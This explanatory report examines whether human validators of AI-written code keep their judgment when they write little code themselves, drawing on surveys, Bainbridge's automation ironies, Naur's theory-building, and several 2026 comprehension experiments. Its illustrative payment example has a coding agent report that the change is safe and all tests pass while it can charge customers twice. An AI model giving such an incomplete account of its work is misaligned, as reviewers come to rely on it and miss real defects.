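# How much hands-on coding people need to stay competent at validating AI-written software

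## What does a validator of AI-written software do, and what could they lose?

Software developers have long checked one another's code before it goes into use. Many now also check AI-written code, because coding agents (AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes on their own) produce a growing share of new software. A validator is a person who decides whether AI-written software is fit for use and answers for that decision. Most of today's validators learned to judge code by writing it. It is unclear whether they can keep judging it well once they write little or none, or how much writing, changing and debugging they would need to do to stay competent. No study appears to have measured the minimum. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on developers and from older fields, such as aviation and medicine, where people supervise machines that do work they once did by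 hand.

### A retry that charges twice

For example, an online shop's checkout sometimes fails because the company that processes its card payments is slow to answer. An engineer gives a coding agent a short specification (a statement of what the software must do): if no answer arrives within ten seconds, send the payment request again, up to three times. The agent edits the code and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that goes to a reviewer before anyone merges it into the product. In an attached summary, the agent reports that the checkout now retries, each request carries a safeguard against duplicates, and all tests pass. A second engineer does the code review, in which she reads the change and approves it, rejects it or sends it back.

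The change can charge a customer twice. If the payment processor doesn't respond within ten seconds, the shop can't know whether the payment failed or went through with only the response lost, so a retry may repeat a successful payment. The usual safeguard is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to a payment so that the processor's system can recognize a repeat and skip the second charge. The agent added a key but put the line that creates it inside the retry loop, so every attempt gets a new key and counts as a new purchase.

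The tests don't catch this. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen case and compares the result with the expected one. These tests replace the payment processor with a stand-in that either accepts or refuses a payment, so they never cover the case where the processor takes the money without responding. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, it may have overlooked this case in both.

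So the code meets its specification but is still unfit for use, because nobody wrote down that a customer must pay only once. Engineers use "verification" for checking software against its specification and "validation" for checking it against what its users need. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two but also notes how loosely researchers use the words. In an earlier study of programmers working with GitHub Copilot, "validation" covered anything a programmer does to become more confident that the code matches the intent. The payment case needs validation in the strict sense, so the engineer has to ask whether anyone could pay twice, whatever the specification contains.

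### Skill, familiarity and attention

She might miss the double charge because she lacks general programming skill. Understanding a piece of code means knowing what it does, why it is built that way and what would happen if it changed. A reviewer who has never dealt with lost network responses can look at a loop, a key and a row of passing tests and see no problem. She may never have had the skill, or she may have lost it through lack of use, which is called skill fade. Either way, the remedy is instruction and practice on any code, including training exercises.

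If the agent had put the key in the right place, before the loop, a reviewer with twenty years' experience who joined the shop last week would approve those lines, and the lines themselves would be correct. But elsewhere in the system, a background job looks every few minutes for orders with the status "unpaid" and sends them through the checkout again, each with a new key. An order whose three attempts all got no response goes through again, and the customer pays twice. The pull request doesn't mention the job. The reviewer lacks familiarity, which is knowledge of a particular code base as distinct from programming in general. Exercises won't supply it, but time spent in this system might, or a conversation with whoever built the job.

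A skilled reviewer who knows the code base can still miss bugs by not looking closely. After approving thirty sound changes from the agent since the morning, he skims the next one. This is automation complacency, the habit of checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. Neither a programming course nor a tour of the code base would help him, but smaller batches might, or an automatic check that flags the suspicious line. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimates in retrospect that an AI reviewer reading every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the check would have been useful, but it would still have missed about two thirds.

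In practice the three are hard to separate, because unfamiliar code is tiring to read and a tired reader skims. An experimenter can deliberately put an error like the misplaced key into code (a seeded fault) and count how many reviewers find it, but the count won't show what the others lacked. A manager who guesses wrong about what reviewers lack will pay for coding exercises when they needed fewer pull requests.

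A team can also lose familiarity with its software. Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work. A single developer can have this gap, but *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines the term more narrowly, as the erosion over time of a team's shared understanding of its software. Storey's example is a student team in her entrepreneurship course that built a product quickly and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, meaning messy code and hurried shortcuts. When Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

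She adds a further term, intent debt, for goals and constraints that nobody has written down. The shop has both kinds. The missing rule that each customer pays once is intent debt. If no one remaining on the team knows why the background job exists, that is cognitive debt, and careful reading of the pull request won't repay it. Storey doesn't claim the problem is new, or that any one person ever understood a whole system. Her claim is about speed: people who write code by hand, even badly, build at least a partial picture of it along the way, while people who accept generated code may not. (Experiments that test this come in the next section.)

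### From writing to approving

Hands-on contact means direct work on the software itself. It comes in several forms, which one can order by how much of the solution the person has to supply:

- Writing. The engineer composes the retry herself and must decide what ten seconds of silence means before there is any code at all.
- Changing. She alters a retry that already exists, and has to find out what else depends on it.
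- Debugging. She starts from a complaint about two charges on one card and works back to the line that caused them.
- Running. She starts the checkout, cuts the connection at an awkward moment and counts the charges. This exposes the fault without necessarily exposing its cause, and only if she thinks of that moment.
- Reading. She follows the lines and works out in her head what they would do. Close reading counts as hands-on contact. Scrolling doesn't.
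- Approving on a summary. She reads the agent's description and the test results and never opens the code. This is no longer hands-on contact.

This order does not rank the forms of practice by how well they keep people competent. An hour spent on a strange bug may well teach more than an hour of writing routine code, but that needs to be tested by experiment. The order also doesn't account for who does the thinking. Unaided practice means doing the task oneself without AI producing the solution, and any of these forms can stop being unaided. If an engineer pastes the customer's complaint into an agent and accepts the repair, the agent has debugged the checkout. Reviewers can hand over the thinking too. Määttä and colleagues point out that developers can now evaluate code indirectly, by asking an AI to criticise or test it, and that they tend to avoid the effort of understanding code whenever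 finishing the task comes first.

### How far the work has moved

At some companies, people now do little of the work at the top of that list. 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* (May 2026) reports that Google said in April 2026 that AI generated three quarters of its new code, and that Microsoft's chief executive put his company's share at up to 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic says AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

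Such shares depend heavily on what the company counts. Anthropic's leaders have said 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure covers only lines merged into production that the company can trace to its model Claude, and the other 20 percent includes automatically generated lines that no person typed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90 percent claim. The companies reporting these shares also sell AI and are describing their own work.

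The numbers are less reliable outside them. A blog post, *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), reports a survey of 7,258 web developers who estimated that AI generated 56 percent of their code on average, up from about 28 percent in 2025. Few people can estimate such a share accurately, so the doubling is more informative than the level. Use of the tools has certainly spread, from 44 percent of surveyed developers in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the 2026 edition of the same survey, reported in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the leading uses are generating code in areas the developer already knows (67 percent) and debugging (61 percent), while only 20 percent use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers are delegating the work they are best placed to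 check, but they learned to check it by doing it themselves.

The amount of code per person has also grown. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate productivity gains, but they are a fair measure of how much someone would have to read. Anthropic now describes human review as a bottleneck. One of its employees had written no code for about five months. Marc Backes, a senior engineer at another firm, describes in Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) an industry in which even reading code has become "the old way".

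### What developers report about their skills

Developers who spoke anonymously to 404 Media said they were losing the ability to do their jobs as well as before. One interviewee, a designer at a mid-sized company, saw no way to evaluate changes as broad as the ones agents were making there. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they no longer understand why. ITPro's *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* reports that 63 percent of 1,000 developers surveyed by the software company Adaptavist say AI has reduced what they learn through hands-on coding. In IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding*, Cassidy Williams of GitHub says it is a warning sign when developers can't answer questions about code submitted under their own name.

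The Stack Overflow survey is the largest source, but news outlets describe its most relevant figure differently. IT Brew reports that 59 percent of developers intentionally avoid AI at times, and that 17 percent give the loss of job skills as a reason. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* also reports 17 percent from the survey, but for developers who worry that AI may replace them. Losing one's skills and losing one's job are different fears, so the figure is weak evidence for either. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) has a clearer result. It reports that 48 percent trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and under 7 percent trust it for many tasks including important decisions. Nearly half of them therefore base their trust on their ability to verify, which is itself in doubt.

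In ITPro's *The challenge now is making sure the next generation develops those same foundations*, the training company O'Reilly argues that developers aren't losing skills but are using the time AI saves them to learn new ones. O'Reilly reports that use of its "programming fundamentals" material fell 74 percent in a year, and takes this to mean that people now learn the basics on the job with AI's help. The drop could equally mean that people have stopped learning the basics, and course traffic can't show which explanation is right.

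Nobody in these surveys and interviews was tested before and after a year of using coding agents, so the reports don't measure changes in skill. Our World in Data cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, and 404 Media sought out people who were disillusioned. The reports could overstate decline if people mistake boredom or worry for it, or understate it if people decline without noticing. Storey cites work by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt AI output with little scrutiny grow more confident even when the AI is wrong. The reports are a reason to run before-and-after tests, but they are weak evidence that skills have declined.

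### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) addressed this question in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain an irony in her sense as a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to reduce. Designers think human operators are unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs require abilities that operators used to develop by running the plant by hand, and automation has removed that practice.

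Her account of those abilities closely matches skill, familiarity and attention. She argued that operators retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and acquire it only through use and feedback, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. They also keep a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to form, so some came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build it. Citing vigilance research, she said that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

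She proposed separate remedies. To maintain their skill, operators should have a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is impractical. (Some professions have a similar rule, called a recency requirement, under which a licence holder must have done a task a set number of times within a set period.) To form a running picture, operators need time, which automatic responses or reactions drilled on a simulator can provide where necessary. For attention, she proposed alarms, but asked who would notice when the alarms failed. And if a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even where that is less efficient. An eightfold rise in merged code makes that pace much harder to maintain.

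The post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her argument to AI agents that do office work while a human watches. The argument fits code review well, but not completely. Her most concrete evidence of skill decay concerns manual control, specifically the gain and timing of an operator's adjustments, which has no counterpart in code review. Operators may also have only seconds to act, whereas reviewers can usually stop, run the code and return to it the next day. Her bleakest claim, that a person has "an impossible task" when checking in real time a computer installed for its better judgement, therefore applies less to code review. Reviewers with enough time can check a great deal, though they may not be given that time.

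Two of her points apply to software almost unchanged. She reported a concern that the monitors of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If that holds for software, the good performance of today's experienced validators is weak evidence of how well they will do once their early practice is far behind them, or how well people who never had that practice will do. She also observed that frequent alarms at least give operators experience of thinking about the process. The most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may therefore require the largest investment in operator training.

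## Do developers understand code they prompted as well as code they wrote?

Storey claims that people build a mental picture of a program while writing it, and may not when they accept generated code. Four experiments from 2026, with 35 to 55 people each, tested roughly this by having people produce code by hand or with AI, then checking what they knew once the AI was taken away. In all four, people knew less after relying on AI, either about the code itself or about the tools it used. But there was no gap on one kind of question that matters a great deal to validators, and two smaller studies found no clear loss.

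### Finding faults in written, prompted and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to a validator's work. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers, all with at least basic knowledge of Java. Each was given three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different kinds of customer. They solved one task by hand and another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. For the third, they only read the description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They didn't tell participants that a test of understanding would follow, so that nobody would study the code more than usual.

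Both solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then put four faults into each, and five into a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. A fault might shift a count by one, reverse a condition, or swap a plus for a minus. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without running it or asking an AI.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Estimated seconds per fault found | Share of markings that were wrong |
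|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 | 2.4% |
| Prompted | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 | 12.7% |

On plain averages, people checked self-written code 20 percent faster than prompted code and found 11 percent more of its faults. Oertel and colleagues didn't test those two differences separately. They tested the time per fault found, which combines both, and self-written code needed 21.7 percent less of it. The result is statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.043, where the usual threshold is 0.05), and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 and 38 percent. The advantage of prompted over unseen code is much more secure: 52.3 percent less time per fault, with p below 0.001. (One sentence in the paper has the comparison of self-written and unseen code the wrong way round. By its own estimates,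 unseen code took 2.7 times as long per fault.)

Of the three conditions, the unseen one is most like the payment example, where the reviewer took no part in producing the code. People in that condition missed a third of the faults and more often marked sound lines as faulty. Writing prompts, reading the answers and fixing what didn't work gave people most of the advantage of writing the code by hand. If this holds for larger software, developers lose more understanding when they move from chatting with an assistant to approving an agent's finished work than they did when they stopped typing the code themselves.

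The experiment may overstate how much writing the code would help people find errors that were in it from the start, because each seeded fault replaced something that used to work. Participants said they had spotted 59 percent of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original line, compared with 34 percent in prompted code. When an agent makes a mistake, like the payment key inside the retry loop, there is no correct original to remember. Oertel and colleagues concede that they may partly have measured recall. They also found that people who rated their understanding of a solution higher needed less time per fault, which suggests that understanding played a part too.

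Prompting was much faster. Participants took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average to solve a task by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant, and checking the prompted code later took only half a minute longer. For one small function, that saves time overall, but they also missed 20 percent of the faults in code they had prompted, compared with 11.5 percent in code they had written. They didn't spend the saved time on extra checks. Screen recordings showed them running the program and its tests about as often in both conditions, and ten people said in interviews that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One had stopped as soon as the tests passed and called it a problem for their future self.

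In an unplanned analysis, people who kept more of the assistant's lines were slower to find faults in the resulting code, as were people who copied more of the task description into their prompts. Those who did both were slower still.

### Explaining and extending a program that an agent wrote

Users of a chat assistant have to fit its code into their program themselves, while an agent does this for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how this difference affects understanding. The study had 54 computer science students at two American colleges build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files directly and showed them each edit to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave at most five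 generic lines at a time, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The study therefore compares two ways of using AI and doesn't directly test working without it.

Afterwards each student answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Agent users did clearly worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations (p < 0.002), which researchers conventionally call a large effect. A simple average over the four types of question comes to about 67 percent for agent users and 84 percent for chatbot users, but the types differ a lot:

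- Shown two equivalent snippets and asked which one was theirs, chatbot users were right 96 percent of the time and agent users 59 percent. Guessing would give 50.
- Asked what a piece of their code was for, chatbot users scored 86 percent and agent users 63 percent.
- Asked to pick out the names of functions and page elements in their code, they scored 79 and 70 percent.
- Asked what would happen to the website if a given piece of code changed, they scored 75 and 74 percent, which is no difference.

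The first result matters least for validation, since a reviewer doesn't need to recognise her own phrasing. The second is better evidence of lost understanding. The last weakens the conclusion that agent users simply don't understand their programs, because predicting the effect of a change is a large part of validation. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. The scores fit the latter explanation better, because chatbot users found the questions about changes harder than those about purpose, so they can't have been very easy. People can also learn a good deal about a game's behaviour by playing it.

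Code length may explain part of the gap. The agent users' game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, mostly because the agent users had finished more of the task. Longer code is harder to keep in mind, and agent users with shorter files did better on the questions. However, the gap remained when Balepur and colleagues controlled for how complete each game was.

All students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game with only the chatbot to help. They had to let a player win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. Agent users did about as well as the others, scoring roughly four points out of a hundred higher, a difference that could easily be chance. They should have done worse if they understood their code less well.

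The difference in starting code explains this result. Agent users had handed in more complete games, and it is easier to add a new way of winning to a game that already detects wins. The scoring added to this advantage, because a game without any win detection automatically failed the rules about the four corners. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally complete, the result reversed and the agent users scored lower. In the researchers' summary model, better starting code raised the agent users' score by about 18 points and weaker comprehension lowered it by about 20, so the two effects nearly cancelled.

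This reversal is weaker evidence than the gap in comprehension, because students were randomly assigned a tool but not the completeness of their first game. Nearly all agent users produced good first versions whatever their ability, while among chatbot users mainly the stronger programmers did. Among students with equally complete games, the chatbot users may therefore have been better programmers to begin with. Balepur and colleagues allowed for ability with a 12-question quiz at the start, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Their analysis offers a plausible explanation of why poor understanding didn't show up in the results of the extension task, and suggests that it might if the starting code were no better than what people would have written.

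On the same quiz, students with more background knowledge didn't produce better first versions with the agent, but they did understand them better. This matters to anyone who hires or assigns validators, because you could no longer tell who could explain the code by whether it worked. Careful review partly closed the gap. Seven students who approved the agent's edits file by file averaged 78 percent on the questions, against 62 percent for six who let edits through by sending the next prompt. These seven still scored below the chatbot group's average, and they had also known more to begin with.

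In both experiments, people who felt they understood their code less did worse. This makes developers' reports that their skills are declining a little more credible, although rating one small program a few minutes after finishing it is much easier than judging how one's skills have changed over a year. Balepur's agent users recognised that they understood less but still wanted the agent for their next task. One of them asked what the point of learning all this was when the AI could build it.

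### Learning a new library with AI

Besides understanding a particular piece of code, validators need general knowledge of the tools it uses. They have to keep learning, because an agent may choose a library (a package of ready-made code) they have never used. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of learning at Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people, most of them freelance or professional developers, who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

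The participants had 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering concepts, reading code and debugging.

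The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), which is smaller than Balepur's but still substantial. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 percent, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points, and Anthropic's own summary gives averages of about 50 percent with AI and 65 percent without. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, which wasn't a significant difference. Some people spent so long writing questions to the assistant that they used up the time it saved.

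The gap was widest on debugging and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin connect this to the errors participants encountered. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working on the tasks, against one in the AI group, and fixing some of them required understanding the concepts tested in the quiz. The breakdown by question type was exploratory and needs repeating. If it holds, it is worrying for validation, because an assistant that prevents errors also removes chances to learn what errors look like. Some of Oertel's participants similarly said they knew where to look for faults later because they had made mistakes while writing the code.

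Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
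| Delegation | Had the AI write everything and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Started with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Half of these 24 people used one of the first three patterns, and together they averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the group without AI. It is tempting to conclude that AI does no harm as long as people ask for explanations. But nobody assigned the patterns at random. Someone who asks how a library works may be more curious or more able than someone who asks for finished code, and would perhaps have scored well anyway. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and also scored lowest, which is what one would expect if they were struggling from the start. And the figure of 86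 percent comes from two people. The experiment shows that access to the assistant lowered the average score. It can't show that a participant would have scored higher by switching patterns. (Methods for staying engaged come up again in a later section.)

### After two days

A quiz taken straight after the work might miss later changes in how well people remember the code. People who wrote their own code could forget it as fast as others forget generated code, or the gap between them could widen. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) tested its participants twice. It analysed 55 undergraduates at an Australian university who solved three introductory C programming tasks, 29 with ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 and 26 with web search with the AI features removed. The ChatGPT group did better on the tasks, with 89 percent against 69 percent. The students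 then answered ten open questions about the tasks and the code without seeing what they had submitted.

The ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the group without AI scored 53. When the students answered the same questions 48 hours later, the scores were 39 and 52 percent. The rates of forgetting did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.391), so the difference arose during the work. One question asked for any line of code from the student's own submission. Right after the session, 85 percent of those without AI could give one accurately, against 48 percent of those with ChatGPT. Two days later, 41 percent of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line even in part, compared with one of the 26 students in the other group.

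The stable gap is weaker evidence about forgetting than it seems. Answering questions helps people remember the answers, so the first quiz may have slowed forgetting in both groups, and two days is a short interval. Bergh and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which novices learning Python coded better with AI and showed no significant difference in retention, either immediately or a week later. People in the ChatGPT group also used it in different ways. About half pasted in the instructions and accepted the solution, while the rest wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The loss may therefore have been larger than average in the first half and small or absent in the second, but the researchers didn't compare them.

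### Two small studies without a clear loss

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, by Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, compared 21 people working with and without AI and found no major difference in comprehension, according to Oertel and colleagues' summary. If the participants were split into two groups of about ten, the study would probably have missed a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's, so the result doesn't contradict the larger experiments. But it is evidence against the idea that using AI eliminates understanding for everyone.

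Alakmeh and colleagues also sorted their participants by how they relied on AI. Those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks. This fits the spread among Shen and Tamkin's patterns, and it has the same weakness, since participants chose how to work. The abstract published as *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension through the AIRELI Persona Taxonomy* also raises a problem of method that applies to the whole field. Researchers used to judge how well people understood a program by whether they completed a task and how long they took, but when an assistant is available, these measures increasingly reflect how good the AI is.

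Qiao and colleagues studied work on existing ("brownfield") code, where most professional validators spend their time, in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025). According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, 15 participants performed better with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot but understood the code base no better. Those who frequently went back to verify what the assistant had produced understood it much better than the others. Unlike in the other experiments, AI didn't reduce understanding. The study is too small to settle the matter, but the difference makes sense because a developer working without AI on code somebody else wrote years ago has no memory of writing it either, and has to work it out by reading.

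### Why writing might leave more behind

One possible explanation is the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. In a typical experiment, some people read the word pair "hot – cold" while others see "hot – c___" and fill in the rest. The second group later recalls more of the words, even though the answer is obvious and takes hardly any longer. Bergh and colleagues cite research on learning which found that generating and retrieving information often leads to better long-term retention than conditions that produce the best immediate performance. Similarly, a developer who has to decide where the payment key goes should remember that decision, and perhaps the reason for it, better than one who reads a line where an agent has already made the decision.

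Several of the results fit the idea that the benefit of writing code comes from working out the solution. The largest gaps were in recognising one's own snippets and recalling a line of one's own code, the tasks that depend most on remembering what one produced. Prompted code fell between self-written and unseen code, as expected if people who prompt still produce part of the solution. Some AI users in Shen and Tamkin's study retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it. They took longer and did no better on the quiz. If the benefit does come from working out the solution, retyping it shouldn't help, and a company would gain nothing by making its engineers retype an agent's output.

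None of these experiments isolates the generation effect. That would require giving two groups the same code and the same amount of time, and having only one group write it. In most cases, the people who wrote more also spent longer with the material. Bergh's students worked for 24 minutes without AI and 16 with it, and some ChatGPT users finished the last task in under a minute. Bergh and colleagues say they can't separate deeper engagement from longer exposure. Shen and Tamkin's two groups took about equally long and still differed on the quiz, so total time can't be the whole explanation, though their AI group spent much less of it coding. The extra errors could also explain part of that gap without any generation effect.

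The participants' expectations may matter more than any of this. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, each with 172 participants, in which people could hand over part of a memory task to an external aid. Using the aid improved their performance at first, but they then did worse on a memory test they hadn't expected. When people knew the test was coming, the loss almost disappeared, even if they had to use the aid. Neither Oertel nor Balepur told participants that their understanding would be tested, and only 16 percent of Balepur's students said they had expected to have to extend their code. A validator who knows she will be held responsible for a change has a reason to understand it that these participants lacked, so their results may overstate how much understanding she would lose.

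However, one of Balepur's agent users rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite believing that not reviewing them would do harm in the long run. A validator may see no more reason than a student to learn how the code works if people at the company expect the agent to handle the next change too.

### Small tasks, older models and short delays

The programs in these experiments were tiny. Oertel's participants wrote single functions, and Balepur's students built one game in three files. A person can read a program that small in a few minutes and make up for not having written it. Several of Oertel's participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the software, and a few doubted that any amount of effort would let them understand complex generated code as well as code they wrote. These experiments didn't test that. Their programs also had nothing like the shop's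 background job, which is far from the lines under review.

The studies used models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and Qwen3-32B), which are old by the standards of late 2026 and made mistakes that users had to deal with. When Oertel and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B only the description of the grading task, its first attempt failed ten times out of ten. Fixing such failures forces people to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less from the user. Oertel and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could reduce understanding by leaving people less to correct, but that its code may also be closer to what they expect and so easier to follow. Balepur's experiment supports the more pessimistic view, although its agent also ran on an old model.

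Most of the participants weren't professional validators. Balepur and Bergh tested only students, and Oertel's group was mixed. Shen and Tamkin recruited mainly working programmers, and even those with seven or more years of experience scored lower with AI than without it. But they were learning a library that was new to them, so the result shows that experience doesn't protect people from learning less, not whether it protects what they already know.

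None of these experiments measured whether existing skills fade. Each tested people within hours or days on something they first encountered in the session, so a low score means they never learned it. A developer who wrote payment systems by hand for twenty years and has only approved an agent's work since last winter has probably learned little about the new code, but she may still know very well what can go wrong when a network response gets lost. To find out how long that knowledge lasts, researchers would have to test the same people again after months or years without practice.

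## Can someone who no longer writes code still judge it?

Many developers believe that engineers who stop writing code will gradually get worse at judging it. Their reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. To judge a piece of code, a person needs a mental model of it.
2. People get such models by building software.
3. The ability to build software fades without use.
4. So people who stop building software become worse judges of it.

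The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because point 2 is about how people acquire an ability and the conclusion is about how they keep it. A pianist who learned to read music at the keyboard may still be able to follow a score long after her fingers have become too stiff to play well. The argument works only if judging software still depends on building it after a person has learned to do both.

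"Mental model" also has two meanings here. It can mean a picture of a particular program, which is familiarity, or the general knowledge that lets someone form a picture of a program they have never seen, which is skill. Evidence about one may not apply to the other.

### Judging code requires understanding it

The first premise has good support. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews had less to do with defects than they expected. The key part of the work was understanding the code and the change, which the reviewers' tools mostly didn't help with. In interviews, reviewers said they looked only for obvious bugs in code from outside their own code base.

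Researchers now largely take for granted that understanding the code is the main challenge in reviewing it. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which Storey co-wrote, observed ten experienced reviewers as they worked through 25 reviews from their own queues. The researchers chose to study comprehension because they already regarded it as the main challenge, so the study doesn't independently confirm that it is. According to *Confusion in Code Reviews* (2019), which draws partly on a survey of developers, confused reviewers may blindly approve a change.

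The research briefing *modern code review performance and human factors* covers 18 studies of what makes reviewers good. One examined more than 100,000 reviews from open-source projects, including Apache and the Linux kernel, and found that expertise in the relevant part of the system was a good indicator of review quality. The briefing lists similar results from Microsoft and Mozilla. These results are evidence that familiarity with the code helps reviewers, but they don't show how the reviewers gained it. Before coding agents, people who knew a subsystem well had usually written some of it and reviewed a lot of it, so the effects of writing and reviewing are hard to separate.

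### Naur's compiler

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) is the best-known argument that people form mental models of software by building it. Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, which he called their theory of the program, and that the code and documentation are secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world activity it supports, justify why each part is the way it is, and work out how best to change it.

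His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form that a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written one, and group B wanted to build a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

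Group B's compiler therefore turned out well. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

The case supports the argument in one way, because complete documentation wasn't enough for group B to judge its own plans, while the people who had built the original could judge them at a glance. But group B's members were building a compiler at the time, so they lacked familiarity with this design, not practice. The case therefore offers little evidence about people whose general skill has faded. Naur also doesn't mention how much code group A's members were still writing when they reviewed the plans. News of the compiler's later condition came through one of them, which suggests that somebody could still recognise the design after a decade.

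Naur's second example suggests that programmers can also gain a theory of a program in ways other than writing it. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, and a group of its programmers installed it for customers and diagnosed faults. They had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed, and they relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Other programmers ran particular installations with full documentation and guidance from the company, but they regularly had difficulties that the fault finders could easily clear up. Naur describes the fault finders' work as installation and diagnosis, so they may have learned much of what they knew without writing the system.

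Naur also thought newcomers could acquire a theory by working closely with people who already had it, much as music students learn by playing under supervision. But he called rebuilding it from documentation alone "strictly impossible". *Holding A Theory*, a blog post replying to him, argues that this goes too far, because readers can pick up part of the theory from the program itself. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues gives the reply some support, since people found about two thirds of the faults in code they had never seen. However, they were reading single functions, while Naur based his claim on his and his colleagues' experience with large programs, where much of what matters isn't visible in any one place.

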